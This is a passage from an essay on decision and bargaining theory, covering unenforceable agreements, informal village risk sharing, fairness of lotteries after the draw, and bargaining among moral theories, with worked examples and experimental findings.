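The signatures of A and B might stop the regress for agreements that people have actually made. Both chose to commit themselves when heads had a probability of one half, so neither can later substitute a more convenient moment without the other's consent. B can also reject claims based on deals he would have made when he knew less. But this gives signing an importance that it doesn't have in updateless decision theory. B's reason to accept 0 is then closer to McClennen's, because it rests on the plan he and A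 made together and on her relying on him to carry it out.

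## What agreements survive without enforcement?

If the coin lands heads and nobody can make B keep the agreement, he can threaten to walk away, which would leave both parties at the disagreement point, or he can demand a new bargain. Walking away gives him 0, the same as the agreement, so he gains nothing by it. A new bargain gives him a lottery worth 1. A has reason to take his demand seriously, because she would lose 10 if he walked away and he would lose nothing.

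So far, B has had no future dealings with A to protect. Suppose instead that they toss a fresh coin every round. If either reopens the agreement, it ends, and they bargain after every toss from then on. Their discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is how much a unit of utility in the next round is worth to them now. A low δ can mean that they are impatient or that they may not meet again.

After heads, keeping the agreement is worth

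0 + 5δ + 5δ² + … = 5δ/(1 − δ)

to B, and reopening it is worth

1 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 1 + 3δ/(1 − δ).

B does at least as well by keeping his promise if 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, that is, if δ is at least 1/3. The same holds for A after tails. So if A and B are patient and have at least a one in three chance of meeting again after each round, B will accept 0 out of self-interest, even if he doesn't care about keeping his promise and doesn't believe that A reasons as he does.

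The threshold depends on the prizes. If the large prize is L and the small one is s, reopening gains the loser s/2 now but loses him (L − s)/4 in every later round, so δ must be at least 2s/(L + s). With prizes of 10 and 8, the threshold is 0.89, because late bargaining wastes so little that losing the agreement is hardly a punishment. If the coin is loaded, the party it disfavours needs a higher δ to comply. When heads has a probability of 70 per cent, B needs a δ of at least 0.56 and A needs only 0.24. Forgiveness also raises the threshold. If the parties bargain late for just one round after a breach and then return to the agreement, δ must be at least ½.

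If A and B know which toss will be the last, the agreement fails in every round. Whoever loses the last toss will reopen the agreement, so that round is worth 3 to each of them whatever happened before. Reopening in the previous round therefore doesn't reduce the loser's later payoff, so that loser reopens too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier toss.

Softer terms don't help if δ is below 1/3. A and B could give the loser half a unit in each round, through a one in four chance of the small prize. This would halve what he gains by reopening the agreement. But the agreement would be worth 4 a round instead of 5, so its advantage over late bargaining would also halve, from 2 to 1.

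### Binmore's egalitarian agreement

In *Game Theory and the Social Contract* (two volumes, 1994 and 1998) and *Natural Justice* (2005), the economist Ken Binmore imagines two people bargaining behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which of two positions in society each will occupy. If an outside power will enforce the result, they choose the arrangement with the highest average utility, as Harsanyi thought. If there is no such power, whoever gets the worse position can ask to go back behind the veil and draw positions again. Binmore sees no reason why people should feel bound by an imaginary draw that went against them. An agreement then survives only if neither person would gain from another draw, so it must be equally good in both positions.

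In the coin example, either the lucky party could have 10 or the unlucky party could have 2. An enforceable agreement gives the lucky party the 10, so each party expects 5 before the toss. Without enforcement, they need a lottery that is worth the same to both after the toss. If the lucky party gets the 10 with probability 1/6 and the unlucky party otherwise gets the 2, each expects 10 × 1/6 = 2 × 5/6 = 5/3, the same as under an egalitarian rule applied after the toss.

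That comparison is too harsh if the coin is tossed repeatedly. Binmore's theory is about how people choose among the equilibria of a repeated game, which are patterns of behaviour that nobody can gain by abandoning alone. In the repeated coin game, giving the winner 10 every time is an equilibrium once δ reaches 1/3, and over a long series each party averages about 5 a round, whoever wins the first toss. Patient parties can therefore have both equality and the large prizes. They have to give up the large prizes to get equality when a single draw settles everything, as it does for the talents and parents people are born with.

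Binmore regards the imaginary veil as a convention for choosing one equilibrium out of many, much as drivers need a convention about which side of the road to use. In his account the veil doesn't bind anyone, but once people have chosen an equilibrium, it is in their interest to stick to it. This is his reply to the objection that a lucky person who already knows their position has no reason to go back behind the veil. He suggests that the convention grew out of food sharing among foragers, who could not tell which of them would make the next kill. This is plausible, but repeated play can explain food sharing without any veil over people's identities.

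Equality, like a weighted sum, requires a rate of exchange between the parties' utilities. Binmore holds that culture supplies this rate, and that the rate adjusts over time until the fair outcome matches the one the Nash rule would give. In the coin example, people would come to count 1 unit for the unlucky party as equal to 5 for the lucky one, and would settle on (5, 1). Fairness then affects the outcome only when circumstances change faster than the culture does.

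Another problem is that if claims to fair treatment rest on the power to reopen the deal, people too weak to disrupt an agreement have no such claims and must rely on the sympathy of others. Binmore replies that he is describing how fairness norms work and doesn't claim the authority to say how they ought to work. His position is consistent, but it gives little guidance to an outside judge who wants to know whether B deserves anything after heads.

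### When to change the weights

The coin example is unusual because the loser wants to break the agreement. With insurance, the winner wants to break it, since the winner has to hand something over and can gain by walking away.

Two farmers harvest 4 units of food between them each season. One gets 3 and the other gets 1, with equal chances each way, and neither can store any. Each has a utility equal to the natural logarithm of what they eat. A farmer who eats only their own harvest has an expected utility of ½ ln 3 + ½ ln 1 ≈ 0.549 per season, while one who always eats 2 has ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Sharing everything is therefore worth an extra 0.144 per season to each farmer. But after a good harvest, a farmer who refuses to share gains ln 3 − ln 2 ≈ 0.405 at once. If the other farmer would then never share again, full sharing survives only if

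0.144 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.405,

which requires a δ of about 0.74.

Below that level, the lucky farmer will still hand over something. The most he will give is the amount t that leaves him indifferent between giving and leaving:

(1 − δ/2) ln(3 − t) + (δ/2) ln(1 + t) = (1 − δ/2) ln 3.

| Discount factor | Lucky farmer eats | Unlucky farmer eats | Steady harvest that each would value equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
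| 0.5 or less | 3 | 1 | 1.73 |
| 0.6 | 2.59 | 1.41 | 1.91 |
| 0.7 | 2.16 | 1.84 | 1.99 |
| 0.74 or more | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Partial agreements work here because the first bit of food is the most valuable. A little extra is worth three times as much to a farmer with 1 unit as to a farmer with 3. The gain from sharing shrinks as they share more, so the farmers can give up the last, least valuable part of the insurance and keep the rest. At a δ of 0.7, they have lost almost nothing. A and B can't do the same because A loses the same amount for each equal fraction of B's prize.

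Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, give the general rule for agreements without enforcement. Each state of the world has a range of weights at which neither party would rather leave. When a new state arrives, the parties keep the old weights if those are within its range. Otherwise, they move the weights just far enough to enter the range and keep them there until someone again has reason to leave.

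With logarithmic utility, the second farmer's weight relative to the first's equals the second's consumption divided by the first's. Suppose δ is 0.6 and they start with equal weights. When the first farmer has a good season, the second's relative weight must fall from 1 to 0.55 to keep the first from leaving. It stays at 0.55 through any further seasons that favour the first farmer. When the second farmer has a good season, it rises to 1.83. Unlike the shifts between Alice and Bob, these shifts don't depend on who predicted the harvest better.

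At higher discount factors, the weights eventually stop moving. Suppose δ is 0.9 and the first farmer, a better negotiator, has secured 2.5 units every season. In the second farmer's first good season, leaving would be worth as much to him as a steady 1.83 units, so the 1.5 he gets under the agreement is no longer enough. The split moves to 2.17 and 1.83, which both farmers will accept in every later season. The first farmer keeps some of his negotiated advantage, whereas a new bargain might remove all of it.

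The size and frequency of losses also matter. In an example by Ligon and colleagues, two households with logarithmic utility each have a 10 per cent chance of losing half their income in any period. Full sharing now requires a δ above 0.965, and no sharing is possible below 0.855. Between these values, help resembles a loan. A household that suffers a loss receives less than full compensation, then repays part of it when the households' incomes are equal. If the other household then suffers a loss, the remaining debt is cancelled and the roles reverse. With three levels of income, a household may have to pay the other even when it is the poorer of the two.

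Ligon and colleagues built on work by Thomas and Worrall, who found a similar rule for wages in 1988. An employer insures a worker by paying a steady wage, but the worker can quit for a better offer and the employer can hire someone cheaper. The wage stays the same until outside wages rise or fall enough to make one of them want to leave. In 1996, Kocherlakota showed that when two people with symmetric risks insure each other, their promised utilities settle into a long-run pattern that doesn't depend on their starting values.

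All these agreements depend on a punishment that the innocent party might not want to carry out. If the farmers stop sharing after a breach, both would gain by forgiving it and starting again. Ligon and colleagues answer that the farmers can replace the punishment with a new efficient agreement that gives the offender no more than he would get alone. The other farmer then gets all the benefit of renewed cooperation and has no reason to offer better terms.

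### Evidence from Indian villages

Ligon and colleagues tested their rule on six years of records from 34 to 36 households in each of three villages in southern India. If villagers had pooled their risks fully, a household's consumption would have followed the village total regardless of its own income, but earlier research had found that income did matter. The rule with shifting weights predicted consumption better than full pooling in all three villages. It also did better than a version in which the weights return to their starting values whenever possible.

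The rule explained how a household's consumption responded to changes in its income, but it was worse at explaining who consumed more on average. Wealthier households consumed less than it predicted. To estimate it, Ligon and colleagues had to ignore saving and scale down household incomes to match total consumption. The adjustment was large in one village, where recorded income was about two to three times recorded consumption.

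Another problem is that people who leave a village-wide arrangement can form a smaller group with others who leave, as Bold and Broer point out in *Risk-sharing in Village Economies Revisited*. They also point out that the standard model makes consumption respond more to good luck than to bad, because people are tempted to leave mostly when they have good luck, and that this doesn't fit the evidence. In *Structural Experimentation to Distinguish between Models of Risk Sharing with Frictions*, Ligon and Schechter used games in rural Paraguay to find out what prevents villagers from sharing risk fully. Players in some villages behaved as though the problem was that people could leave. In most villages, the results fitted a model in which people can hide their investments, but no single model explained everything.

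### Keeping agreements after the draw

It is hard to tell from such records whether anyone broke an agreement. *Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information* (Barr, 2003) reports an experiment with 678 people in 23 Zimbabwean villages that included agreements people could break. Each person chose one of six gambles, each with two equally likely payoffs. The safest paid 100 Zimbabwean dollars either way, and the riskiest paid 400 or nothing. A day of casual labour paid about 200. The next day most villagers could play again in groups they formed themselves, and each group would divide its winnings equally.

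In eight villages, nobody could leave a group once they had joined. In another six, members could leave secretly after seeing the result of their own gamble, and in six more they could leave only by raising a hand in front of everyone. If two people each chose a gamble that paid 300 or 60 and only one won, sharing would give them 180 each, so the winner could gain 120 by leaving.

| Rule for leaving | Joined a group | Winners who left |
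| --- | --- | --- |
| Not allowed | 69 per cent | — |
| In secret | 64 of 157 | 7 of 32 |
| In public | 66 of 183 | 1 of 34 |

Even when they could leave in secret, 25 of the 32 winners stayed and shared. The last section had trouble justifying this behaviour, since they gave up money after the draw with no formal penalty for keeping it. But members of a small group could probably guess who had left, and would meet them again the next day. People also chose whom to join, so people nobody trusted may never have had an agreement to break.

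Weak enforcement mainly kept people from making agreements at all. They also took less risk. Over a quarter of people in the villages with binding groups chose one of the two riskiest gambles, compared with 10 to 13 per cent elsewhere. Where people could leave, group members took no more risk than those who played alone.

Barr expected public exits to encourage larger groups, because they made breaches rarer. Instead, groups were smaller than in the villages with secret exits, and none had more than five members. She suggests that some people dislike conflict and that others stay out because they fear giving in to temptation and being ashamed. Barr and Genicot (2008), in *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information*, similarly suggest that punishing others is costly or that people's preferences change over time. Someone who refuses to sign an agreement because they expect to break it behaves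 like the sophisticated chooser of decision theory.

The groups somewhat resembled real ones. Barr compared them with records of who had helped whom in five of the villages and found a correlation in four, though only at the 10 per cent significance level.

The Zimbabwean game was played once, so it can't show how the length of a relationship affects compliance. In *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment*, Charness and Genicot (2008) varied the expected length with 94 people, matched anonymously in pairs, at a laboratory in Los Angeles. In every round, each member of a pair had a fixed income and one of them, chosen at random, received another 200 units. Each could then give the other any amount. After each round, the pair continued with a probability of 80 per cent in some sessions and 90 per cent in others. This probability serves as δ.

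Charness and Genicot paid people for only one randomly chosen round, at a dollar for every 17 units. If they had paid for every round, good and bad luck would have mostly cancelled out and people would have had little need for insurance. They also estimated each person's aversion to risk from an earlier investment choice, and used it to predict how much two self-interested people could sustain. When both had a fixed income of 70, full insurance meant a gift of 100 from whoever received the extra 200. The predictions and the median gifts were:

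| | 80% chance of continuing: predicted | Actual | 90% chance of continuing: predicted | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More averse to risk | 12 | 20 | 100 | 70 |
| Less averse to risk | 0 | 15 | 31 | 20 |

Gifts rose with the chance that the interaction would continue and with risk aversion, as the theory predicts. Generosity alone wouldn't explain either pattern. But people gave more than predicted when the theory predicted little or no sharing, and less when it predicted a lot. Larger first-round gifts also led partners to give more in return, and people gave less after receiving less than they had expected.

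The average gift from people who received the 200 fell from 47.5 when both partners had the same fixed income to 34.2 when one had 20 and the other had 120. The theory predicts more sharing in the unequal case, because the poorer person has more to fear from losing the insurance. Charness and Genicot think that equal partners may find it easier to settle on a pattern or to identify with each other. Their participants couldn't talk, so they had to work out an agreement from the gifts alone, and an even split is easier to find that way than an uneven one.

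### Signing before the news arrives

Even when a court will enforce a contract, nobody can be made to sign it, so news that arrives before signing can prevent an agreement. *Bargaining over Risky Assets* (Yıldız, 2002) models two risk-averse people who own assets that will pay out on a fixed date. They can take turns offering contracts to share the risk, and waiting does not in itself make either of them worse off. But news about the payouts keeps arriving, and each piece makes some contracts worse for one of them than having no contract.

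The two farmers would face the same problem if they could sign a binding contract for a single season while forecasts came in. A farmer with probability p of the good harvest will accept a steady share only if it is at least 3ᵖ units. At even odds, each will accept anything above 1.73, so they can agree on 2 each. Once one farmer's probability passes 63 per cent, he will refuse an even split. At 80 per cent he wants at least 2.41, and the other will let him have up to 2.75. When his good harvest is certain, he wants at least 3 and the other will let him have at most 3, so neither can gain from a contract.

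Yıldız proves that this loss of opportunities is enough to make immediate agreement an equilibrium, and that every equilibrium gives the parties the same payoffs. The agreement is Pareto optimal given the parties' beliefs at the time of the first offer. The timing of news also affects bargaining power, because whoever makes the last offer before important news arrives can claim most of the gain from insuring against it. Yıldız suggests that wage negotiations that begin before the old contract expires work similarly, as do settlement talks held while a court is still deciding parts of a case.

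The result requires a wide enough choice of contracts. In one of Yıldız's examples, the parties can only buy and sell shares in their assets, and each is almost certain that the next piece of news will favour their own. Both wait for better terms, expecting utilities of 4 and about 4.2. A bet on the news would have been worth 4.5 to each, but they cannot make one.

Offers must also expire before the outcome is known. If the first farmer offers to split the harvest evenly and leaves the offer open until the season is over, the second farmer will wait and accept only if his own harvest is bad. The first farmer would then eat 2 units in his good seasons and 1 in his bad ones, so he is better off making no offer.

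## Is a fair lottery still fair after the draw?

Binmore's unlucky person can ask for another draw because nobody has the power to hold them to the first. Someone who loses a real draw might make the same request on grounds of fairness, even if the result is enforceable. Suppose a mother has one treat, which she can't divide, and two children, Abby and Ben, with equal claims to it. The treat is worth a utility of 1 to whichever child gets it, and going without is worth 0. With Abby's utility written first, the mother's options are:

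| Option | After heads | After tails | Abby's chance | Ben's chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Give it to Abby | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Give it to Ben | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Toss a fair coin | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | ½ | ½ |

### Diamond's objection

A merged agent that maximises the unweighted sum of the children's utilities is indifferent between these options, because the sum is always 1. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the toss is better because it gives both children a fair chance, whereas giving the treat straight to Abby leaves Ben with no chance.

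This objection conflicts with a very weak principle of rational choice, which Bradley and Stefánsson call State Dominance in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*: if two options lead to equally good outcomes in every state of the world, they are equally good. If the mother doesn't mind which child has the treat, tossing the coin leads to an outcome as good as giving the treat to Abby, whether the coin lands heads or tails. So she should also be indifferent between the two options before the toss. Anyone who agrees with Diamond must either reject State Dominance or say that the outcomes differ in some way that the table leaves out. Harsanyi's theorem can't accommodate a strict preference for the toss as the table stands, because it assumes that the group obeys expected utility theory.

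An indifferent agent can still toss the coin, but it won't give up anything to do so. If Abby got 1.01 from each treat and Ben got 1, giving Abby the treat would produce a sum of 1.01 and tossing would produce an expected sum of 1.005, so the agent would give her every treat. An agent that maximised the product of the children's expected utilities would toss every time, because the product is about ¼ with the toss and 0 without it.

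Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who make decisions for others are bound by the same standards of rationality as when they choose for themselves. Peitler agrees and offers three explanations of why the toss seems better. The children may care about being treated alike. If so, a public toss benefits them, but that benefit should be counted in their utilities, and a secret toss wouldn't provide it. A toss is also a natural way to break a tie, and it stops a biased parent from choosing a favourite. None of these explanations gives an unbiased mother a reason to value equal chances for their own sake.

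### The mother who tossed once

*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) describes a mother with one treat and two children, Abby and Ben. She shares Diamond's view and strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child. She tosses the coin and Abby wins. Ben then points out that his mother still has a coin and a treat, so by her own preferences she should toss again rather than give Abby the treat.

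If the past doesn't matter, Ben is right. His mother has the same three options as before, so she should make the same choice. But if Ben wins the second toss, Abby can use the same argument to get a third toss, and so on, so neither child ever gets the treat. If the mother allows only one extra toss, and only when Ben loses the first, Abby's chance of getting the treat falls to ½ × ½ = ¼, which makes the whole procedure unfair.

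Machina answers that Ben has already had a fair chance, so the first toss still affects what the mother should do even though it is over. She is resolute in McClennen's sense and gives the treat to Abby. Machina argues that people who call her inconsistent assume a choice should depend only on what can still happen. Someone who prefers the toss has already rejected the kind of separate evaluation on which that assumption rests.

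It is hard to say which past chances count. Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, describes a similar defence by Epstein and Segal, who let decisions depend on the past and calculate people's expected utilities only at a "relevant time". But suppose Abby is the elder child, and she and Ben had equal chances of being born first. If the relevant time is before their births, the mother can give Abby every treat without holding a draw, and tell Ben that he has already had his chance. Most people would say that a chance counts only if it came from a draw held to decide who gets this treat. That restriction is sensible, but it comes from a view about what makes a lottery fair, not from the idea that the past matters.

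### Putting fairness into the outcome

The philosopher John Broome kept expected utility theory but redescribed the outcomes. "Abby has the treat after a fair draw" and "Abby has the treat because her mother picked her" are different outcomes, and the first is better because Ben suffers less unfairness. Suppose the fair draw adds f to the total. Giving the treat to Abby outright is worth 1, while the toss is worth 1 + f whichever way the coin lands. The mother can therefore strictly prefer the toss without violating State Dominance.

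She can also answer Ben when he asks for another toss. Giving the treat to Abby is now worth 1 + f, because Abby won a fair draw. Tossing again can't add another f, since it would give Ben a second chance only because he lost the first. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, explain why the f remains after the toss. The loser's chance didn't improve his well-being, but having had it can still make the result less unfair to him.

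A common objection is that redescribing outcomes can make any behaviour look consistent. Someone who prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples could claim that an apple chosen over an orange is a different outcome from an apple rejected for a pear. Broome's solution was to treat outcomes as different only where the difference gives a person reason to prefer one of them. This rules out the redescription of the fruit, but it also means that expected utility theory can't settle the disagreement between Diamond and Harsanyi, because it can accommodate either view. They have to agree first on whether an equal chance is worth anything.

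It is also unclear how large f should be. For Broome, fairness requires only that people with equal claims get equal amounts. *Treating Broome Fairly* quotes his remark that fairness is perfectly achieved even if the candidates get "none at all". So the mother could be perfectly fair by throwing the treat away. She shouldn't do that, so she needs to know how much fairness is worth compared with a treat.

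Bradley and Stefánsson explain Diamond's preference by the value of the chances themselves. They suggest that a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good. If a chance p is worth √p, for example, two 50% chances are worth about 1.41 in total, while a certainty for one child and no chance for the other are worth 1. The toss then reduces the total value, because it turns two 50% chances into a certainty and nothing. They acknowledge that people who value chances this way will sometimes avoid information and will care about when they learn a result, but argue that such people can still be rational and keep to their plans.

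### A gamble that everyone wants

Diamond thought expected utility theory gives too little weight to people's chances. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue that people often give chances too much weight, and they reject the ex ante Pareto principle. This principle requires choosing an option if it gives every person a higher expected utility than any other option.

In their main example, two ten-year-old children, Adam and Bill, will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She can make only one of two medicines. The first would leave both children with considerably impaired vision (a utility of 0.8). The second would give one child perfect vision (1) and leave the other with a severe impairment (0.65), and either child is equally likely to get the better result. The second medicine has a higher expected utility for each child (0.825 rather than 0.8). But if Teresa knew which child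 would end up worse off from the second, she would choose the first, because she thinks it more important to help that child than to give the other perfect sight.

She doesn't know which child it will be, but she knows she would make the same choice either way. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should make that choice now. Their principle is that if you know you would rightly rank two options the same way in every possible state of the world, you should rank them that way before you learn the state.

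Teresa could reply that a guardian looking after Adam's interests and one looking after Bill's would both choose the second medicine. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve answer that the guardians agree only because they lack information. Teresa can be sure that with full information, one would support the second medicine and the other would oppose it, even though she can't tell which is which. Unlike Alice and Bob, who agreed to the cake bet because their beliefs conflicted, the guardians have the same beliefs, and those beliefs are correct given what they know.

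To see what the argument depends on, suppose that A and B can choose between a safe plan and a gamble on a fair coin:

| Plan | After heads | After tails | Expected utility for each | Sum in either state | Sum of square roots in either state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe plan | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Gamble | (10, 0) | (0, 10) | 5 | 10 | 3.16 |

Both parties prefer the gamble, although it is certain to leave one of them with nothing. A judge who adds their utilities also prefers it in both states, so full information wouldn't change her mind. A judge who adds the square roots of their utilities, and so gives more weight to gains for people who have less, prefers the safe plan in both states. By Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle, she should choose the safe plan against both parties' wishes. She would overrule them whenever the safe plan gave each of them between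 2.5 and 5.

Their principle therefore can't persuade someone who thinks a merged agent should add up utilities. It does reveal a problem for a judge who applies the square roots to the parties' expected utilities. Before the toss, she prefers the gamble because it scores 2√5 ≈ 4.47 and the safe plan scores 4. After the toss, the gamble scores only 3.16, so she would cancel it if she could. A judge who chooses the safe plan from the start never has this regret.

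The principle also allows a judge to value fair chances. If she thinks that having had an equal chance makes the loser's position less unfair, she can add that value to the gamble's score in both states. In the example, she would have to add at least 0.84 on the square-root scale to accept the gamble. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't decide whether equal chances have this kind of value. If equal chances don't, the principle supports Harsanyi in the case of the treat, because a judge who is indifferent about which child gets it after either result should also be indifferent about tossing the coin.

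Another objection is that the principle is paternalistic if Adam and Bill are competent adults. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve offer two replies. Following preferences that rest on incomplete information may not promote someone's autonomy, and the medicine belongs to Teresa, so she doesn't take away any choice that Adam and Bill have a right to make. The second reply doesn't apply to A and B, who are deciding what to do with their own prizes. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also make an exception for someone both parties have appointed to pursue their expected interests, since that person may well have good reason to do what they both want. A merged agent is normally in this position, so it can take the gamble even if an outside judge with the same information would have chosen the safe plan.

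Some decision-makers have both roles. In 2009, a US government panel on preventive medicine advised against routine breast screening for women in their forties. It judged that the expected harms slightly outweighed the expected benefits for each woman, although screening would have greatly helped those with undiagnosed cancer. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that a doctor shouldn't recommend a test that is likely to do the patient more harm than good. But they argue that public officials are also responsible for how health is distributed, and could have reason to take money from services that help everyone a little and use it to make screening worthwhile.

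*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* argues that the definition of this principle is incomplete, and favors a reading on which the principle requires an option only if it is better for everyone under all the relevant ways of picking people out. The gamble is better for A and for B, but if "the person who loses the toss" is also an acceptable description, the gamble is worse for that person, who gets 0 instead of 4. The principle would then no longer require the gamble.

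### What people do after a draw

*When Fair Isn't Fair* (Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on how people respond to demands like Ben's. Participants in a San Diego laboratory divided lottery tickets between two poor Kenyan families, one of which would receive $10. A computer had already assigned ten of the 20 tickets, and the participant assigned the other ten.

Suppose the computer gave all its tickets to the first family. Most people give all of theirs to the second, so that each family has a 50 per cent chance. The experimenters then reveal that the winning ticket is one of the participant's ten, so the second family has won. Before revealing which of the ten it is, they let the participant reassign them. A participant who now divides the ten equally between the families gives the first family another chance in a draw it had lost. If she would always do this,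 the first family's chance from the start was 50 + 25 = 75 per cent, not 50.

In the four main versions of the experiment, which had 239 participants, the most common pattern was for people to equalise the families' overall chances and then switch to an equal split of their own tickets. This happened in 44 per cent of cases. People equalised the overall chances and kept to that in only 17 per cent. Experience with both kinds of decision didn't make the switch less common.

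Andreoni and colleagues also tested whether people cared much about equal chances by offering some participants a larger prize if they gave all ten of their tickets to the family they had favoured less. Even when this would have raised the prize from $10 to $15, participants refused 47 per cent of the time. They saw photographs of the possible recipients but didn't know which family was which, so they weren't guarding against favouritism. This suggests that at least some people value equal chances for reasons that Peitler's explanations don't cover.

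A person who regards her own switching as a weakness should want to prevent it. In another version, 72 people made four decisions that they could revise, and then four in which they could give up the chance to revise. They chose to commit themselves 41 per cent of the time, chose to stay flexible 30 per cent of the time and were otherwise indifferent. But it was mostly people who hadn't been switching who chose commitment:

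| Behaviour in the first four decisions | Chose commitment | Chose flexibility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to an equal split at both opportunities | 17 per cent | over 50 per cent |
| Never revised | over 65 per cent | 12 per cent |

Andreoni and colleagues suspect that many of those who chose commitment just wanted to avoid entering their answers twice. They then asked 46 other people to say in advance what they would do if the winning ticket were one of theirs. People split their own tickets equally in 57 per cent of these plans, and kept the families' overall chances equal in only 16 per cent. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that the most common attitude is a simple rule of treating people equally whenever there is something to divide, regardless of what happened before.

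These plans make it difficult to use the experiment to support Ben. The participants had learned nothing new when they made them, so the switch didn't depend on seeing somebody lose. They seem to have treated the tickets in front of them as a separate problem. When Andreoni and colleagues asked for their reasons, several said they had applied the same logic both times, and none mentioned the conflict. They may not have noticed that the second decision undid the first, or they may have noticed and seen nothing wrong with it.

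The pattern still matters to anyone who needs an agreement to last. Andreoni and colleagues give the example of health insurance. It may seem fair to let everyone buy cover at a reasonable price while they are healthy. Once some of those who declined fall ill, it may seem fair to make insurers cover them too. But if people expect this, they have less reason to buy insurance while healthy.

### Endorsing a choice made behind the veil

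*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants who, unlike those in San Diego, thought they had something to gain from their decisions. Each participant joined a group of four who harvested trees for a bonus, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would help the people in the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible by helping those in the best fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others chose behind a veil of ignorance.

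People behind the veil were more likely to choose to help the worst off in four of the five studies. The exception was a study that called the principles "A" and "B" and showed their effects only in charts. After the harvest, each person learned that they had a new, randomly chosen field and said which principle they would want for another round. Weidinger and colleagues were most interested in people whose principle had helped them in the first round but would not help them in the second. The largest study to report the results by principle found:

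| Original choice | Repeated it after choosing behind the veil | Repeated it after choosing with knowledge of their field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help the worst off | 66 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Collect the most trees | 29 per cent | 33 per cent |

Choosing behind the veil therefore made people more likely to stick to the principle of helping the worst off, but not to the principle of collecting the most trees. This is a problem for A and B, whose early agreement is of the second kind because it gives the large prize to whoever can get it. Seven in ten people who had chosen a similar principle without knowing their position abandoned it when it would no longer help them.

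The results also give limited support to the idea that people accept losses under a rule they chose behind a veil. The second round was hypothetical, so participants lost nothing by staying loyal, and positions were drawn again. Nobody had to give up a prize because of the draw they had originally agreed to. The veil also had no clear effect on loyalty when participants knew that the other members of their group were bots, or when the principles had no descriptions.

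*Lifting the Veil of Ignorance*, a large online survey in Germany, found that telling people their position in the wealth distribution had no significant average effect on how much redistribution they wanted. People who learned that they ranked lower than they had thought even became less averse to inequality, the opposite of what self-interest would predict. But the participants already had some idea of how wealthy they were, so they hadn't formed their original views behind a veil of ignorance.

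### What the merged agent should do after the draw

After Abby wins the toss, a merged agent that only adds up utilities has no reason of its own to give her the treat, because the sum is 1 whichever child gets it. The agent will respect the draw only if the agreement requires it to. Machina's and Broome's views both imply that the agent should give Abby the treat because the draw was fair. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's principle implies the same if fair chances matter, and otherwise leaves the agent indifferent.

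In the coin example, the sum does favour one party, so A gets the 10 after heads. Machina's view also supports this, because B, like Ben, has had his chance. This holds even for an agent that maximises the Nash product, provided the agent applies it to what the parties expected before the toss. On Broome's view, B's equal chance of the large prize also makes it less unfair that he gets nothing. Both arguments would be weaker if the coin had been loaded nine to one against B.

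Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't help B either. After heads, (10, 0) and (0, 2) both leave somebody with nothing, so the judge who adds square roots prefers the larger prize, by 3.16 to 1.41. She would also prefer it after tails, so by the principle of full information she should approve of the agreement before the toss. She would object only if A and B had turned down a safer plan, such as the one worth 4 to each.

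B gets something only if the agent equalises the remaining chances, as most participants in San Diego did. The agent would then toss another coin to choose between (10, 0) and (0, 2), as the parties would have done if they had bargained after heads. If A and B expect the agent to do this whichever way the coin lands, they lose everything they gained by agreeing early.

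## Should one person honour bargains between her own moral views?

In the cases so far, the merged agent has acted for separate parties. One person can face a similar problem if she isn't sure which moral theory is right. Suppose Carol has money to give away. She is 60 per cent confident in a theory on which she should help the poorest people alive today, and 40 per cent confident in one on which she should help future generations. Philosophers call these degrees of confidence credences.

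Carol could maximise expected choiceworthiness, where an action's choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for it according to a theory. She would average the two theories' figures, weighted by her credences, and choose the action with the highest average. But this requires an exchange rate between the theories, which is as hard to find as the one Harsanyi's observer needed between people. A theory she barely believes could also determine her choices if the stakes are high enough according to that theory.

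### The moral parliament

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed that someone like Carol should imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it. The delegates bargain for one another's support and then vote, and Carol does what they decide. Delegates whose theory gives little weight to one issue can concede it in return for support on another.

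Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, worked out what happens if the theories use the Nash solution. Write p for Carol's credence in a theory, u for the utility it assigns to an action and d for its utility at the disagreement point. With two theories, she chooses the action that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂.

Giving a theory higher credence moves the solution towards it. As with A and B, the scale of each utility function makes no difference, so Carol doesn't need a rate of exchange. She does need a disagreement point, but there is no fact about what would happen if her theories failed to agree, because they aren't really bargaining. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory, doing nothing, and a lottery in which one theory, picked at random, determines the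 choice.

The result also depends on how many decisions the theories bargain over at once. In one of their examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in utilitarianism and common-sense morality. With the utilitarian figure first, her options are:

| | Kill one | Let two die |
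| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

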